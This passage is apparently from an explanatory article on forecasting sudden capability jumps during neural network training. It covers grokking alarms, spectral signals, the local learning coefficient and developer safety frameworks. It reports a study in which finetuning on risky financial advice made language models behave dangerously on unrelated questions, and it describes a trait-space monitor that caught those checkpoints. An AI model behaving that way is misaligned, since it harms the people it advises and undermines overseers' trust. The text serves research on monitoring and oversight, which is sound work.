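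| Alarm rule | Grokking runs caught | False alarms | Median lead (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times the usual level | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 |
| 10 times, in two windows in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 |
| 20 times the usual level | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | – |

With the middle rule, only four of the ten alarms were right. If one run in ten grokked, about 15% of alarms would be right at the same rates. The lead time is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 142 to 2,426 steps. On another set of seeds, the rule caught no grokking runs.

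Yet the signal looks excellent by a common summary measure. Given one run that grokked and one that didn't, it scores the one that grokked higher about 93% of the time. This measure doesn't depend on a particular threshold or on when the signal rises. The size of the weights separates the two kinds of run even better over the whole of training, at 98%, but it raised no alarms when Wang and colleagues tested it on new seeds.

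Other spectral and geometric signals also appear before the jump without providing a forecast of it. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) describes earlier experiments on modular arithmetic in which the curvature of the loss rose sharply 600 to 1,600 steps before generalisation, in directions perpendicular to the main path of training. Blocking gradient steps in those directions prevented grokking, but raising the curvature didn't speed it up.

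A second study by Xu, *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026), examined parameter updates in a moving window and measured the gap in size between their strongest directions and the rest. Changes in this gap preceded grokking in all 24 runs with weight decay, compared with one of 24 runs without it. This order is consistent, but a forecast also needs a threshold chosen in advance and a prediction of how long the wait will be. *ILDR* (2026) gives a less favourable account of such signals, describing changes in the size of the weights as usually coming at or after the transition and the lead from spectral measures as generally limited.

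There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that spectral changes always come early. Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, studied when a learned pattern begins to stand out from the random part of a weight matrix. In the simplest case, a linear network learns a target matrix with a single pattern. Let $q$ be the share of the initial error in the weights that remains. For a square matrix with initial weights of standard size, the pattern becomes visible as a separate eigenvalue when

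$$1 - q = q$$

so $q$ is ½. The loss is proportional to $q^2$, so it has already fallen by three quarters. This network has no plateau, and smaller initial weights would make the pattern visible earlier. But the example shows that a clear change in the spectrum can come after most of the improvement in the loss.

A monitor can detect a change accurately and still be poor at forecasting it. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on material such as risky financial advice, which can make a model behave badly even on unrelated questions. During training, they tracked the models' internal vectors along seven directions, including honesty and harmlessness. The monitor missed 1.8% of the checkpoints at which the model behaved dangerously and wrongly flagged 2.0% of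 the safe ones.

These rates depend very little on lead time. There were 217 dangerous checkpoints in 24 dangerous runs, so a monitor that detected every change one checkpoint late would still catch about 89% of the dangerous checkpoints. In 20 of the 24 runs, the alarm came at or before the checkpoint where the behaviour became dangerous. Such a monitor is useful for deciding when to run expensive tests, as Nghiem and colleagues propose, but it doesn't predict how many steps remain before the behaviour becomes dangerous.

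### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient measures how much room the parameters have to move without raising the loss much. Around a minimum, consider the volume $V(\varepsilon)$ of nearby parameter values whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. For small $\varepsilon$, and apart from logarithmic factors,

$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the coefficient. With one parameter $w$ and loss $w^2$, the loss stays within $\varepsilon$ over a range of width $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda = ½$. With loss $w^4$, the width is $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$ and $\lambda = ¼$. At $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the ranges are 0.02 and 0.2 wide. A lower coefficient therefore means a flatter minimum and, loosely, a simpler solution.

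Hoogland and colleagues estimated this coefficient throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They divided training into stages at the points where the coefficient briefly stopped changing. Previous-token heads developed in the stage from step 6,500 to 8,500, and induction heads developed in the next stage, from step 8,500 to 17,000. Finding these stages required no prior knowledge of induction, which is the method's main advantage over Howe's alarm.

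But the researchers looked for the pauses after training, once they had smoothed the whole curve. During a run, it would be hard to distinguish a real pause from a random fluctuation. The coefficient also doesn't show which skill is about to appear. As Barez and colleagues write in their November 2026 survey, nobody has yet shown that it can predict a transition.

Another of Hoogland and colleagues' measurements might give an earlier warning. Before step 6,500, the future previous-token heads had begun to write their results where the future induction heads would read them, although neither the model's answers nor its attention patterns had measurably changed. But to use this as a warning, researchers would have to identify the right pairs of heads before knowing which heads would take on these roles.

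### What a large training run would need

To forecast a particular capability, a developer would first need to know a precursor for it. Howe recommends combining that precursor with an early sign of the behaviour, measuring both often, and calibrating the interval on several smaller runs. The developer would have to recalibrate the interval after any change that affects the pace of training.

If Howe's ratio held for a large model, the alarm for a capability that arrived on day 60 of training would go off around day 51, with a forecast arrival between days 56 and 69. That would leave at least five days to prepare tests or slow the run. However, the ratio comes from one skill in very small networks and could easily differ elsewhere.

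To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 5%, a developer would need 59 runs in which the capability can't form, with no alarm in any of them. That many runs would not be feasible at full scale. Smaller runs of this kind are feasible, but Howe's experience with grokking suggests that thresholds fitted in one setting may fail in another.

A developer would also have to decide what to do after an alarm. Barez and colleagues describe a cycle of measuring a signal, setting limits in advance, intervening when the signal crosses them and testing the model again. They found no published system that carries out the whole cycle at scale.

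Developers' current safety measures rely more on testing and containing models than on forecasting. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, lists sandboxes (isolated computing environments) for models during research, then alignment tests and close monitoring once staff use a model internally. OpenAI identified a dangerous capability in its Astra model by testing what the model could already do. On August 18, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's Preparedness Framework. Two weeks later, after further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that it had. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI is revising the framework and that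 its new monitoring has a compute overhead of about 20%.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the latest, took effect on July 8. It centres on Risk Reports and sets rules for their timing, contents and external review. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the version released in February, welcomed these reports but noted that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

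OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. These outside assessors could record a forecast before the predicted interval begins and check it afterwards, providing the independent test that Howe's predictions lack.
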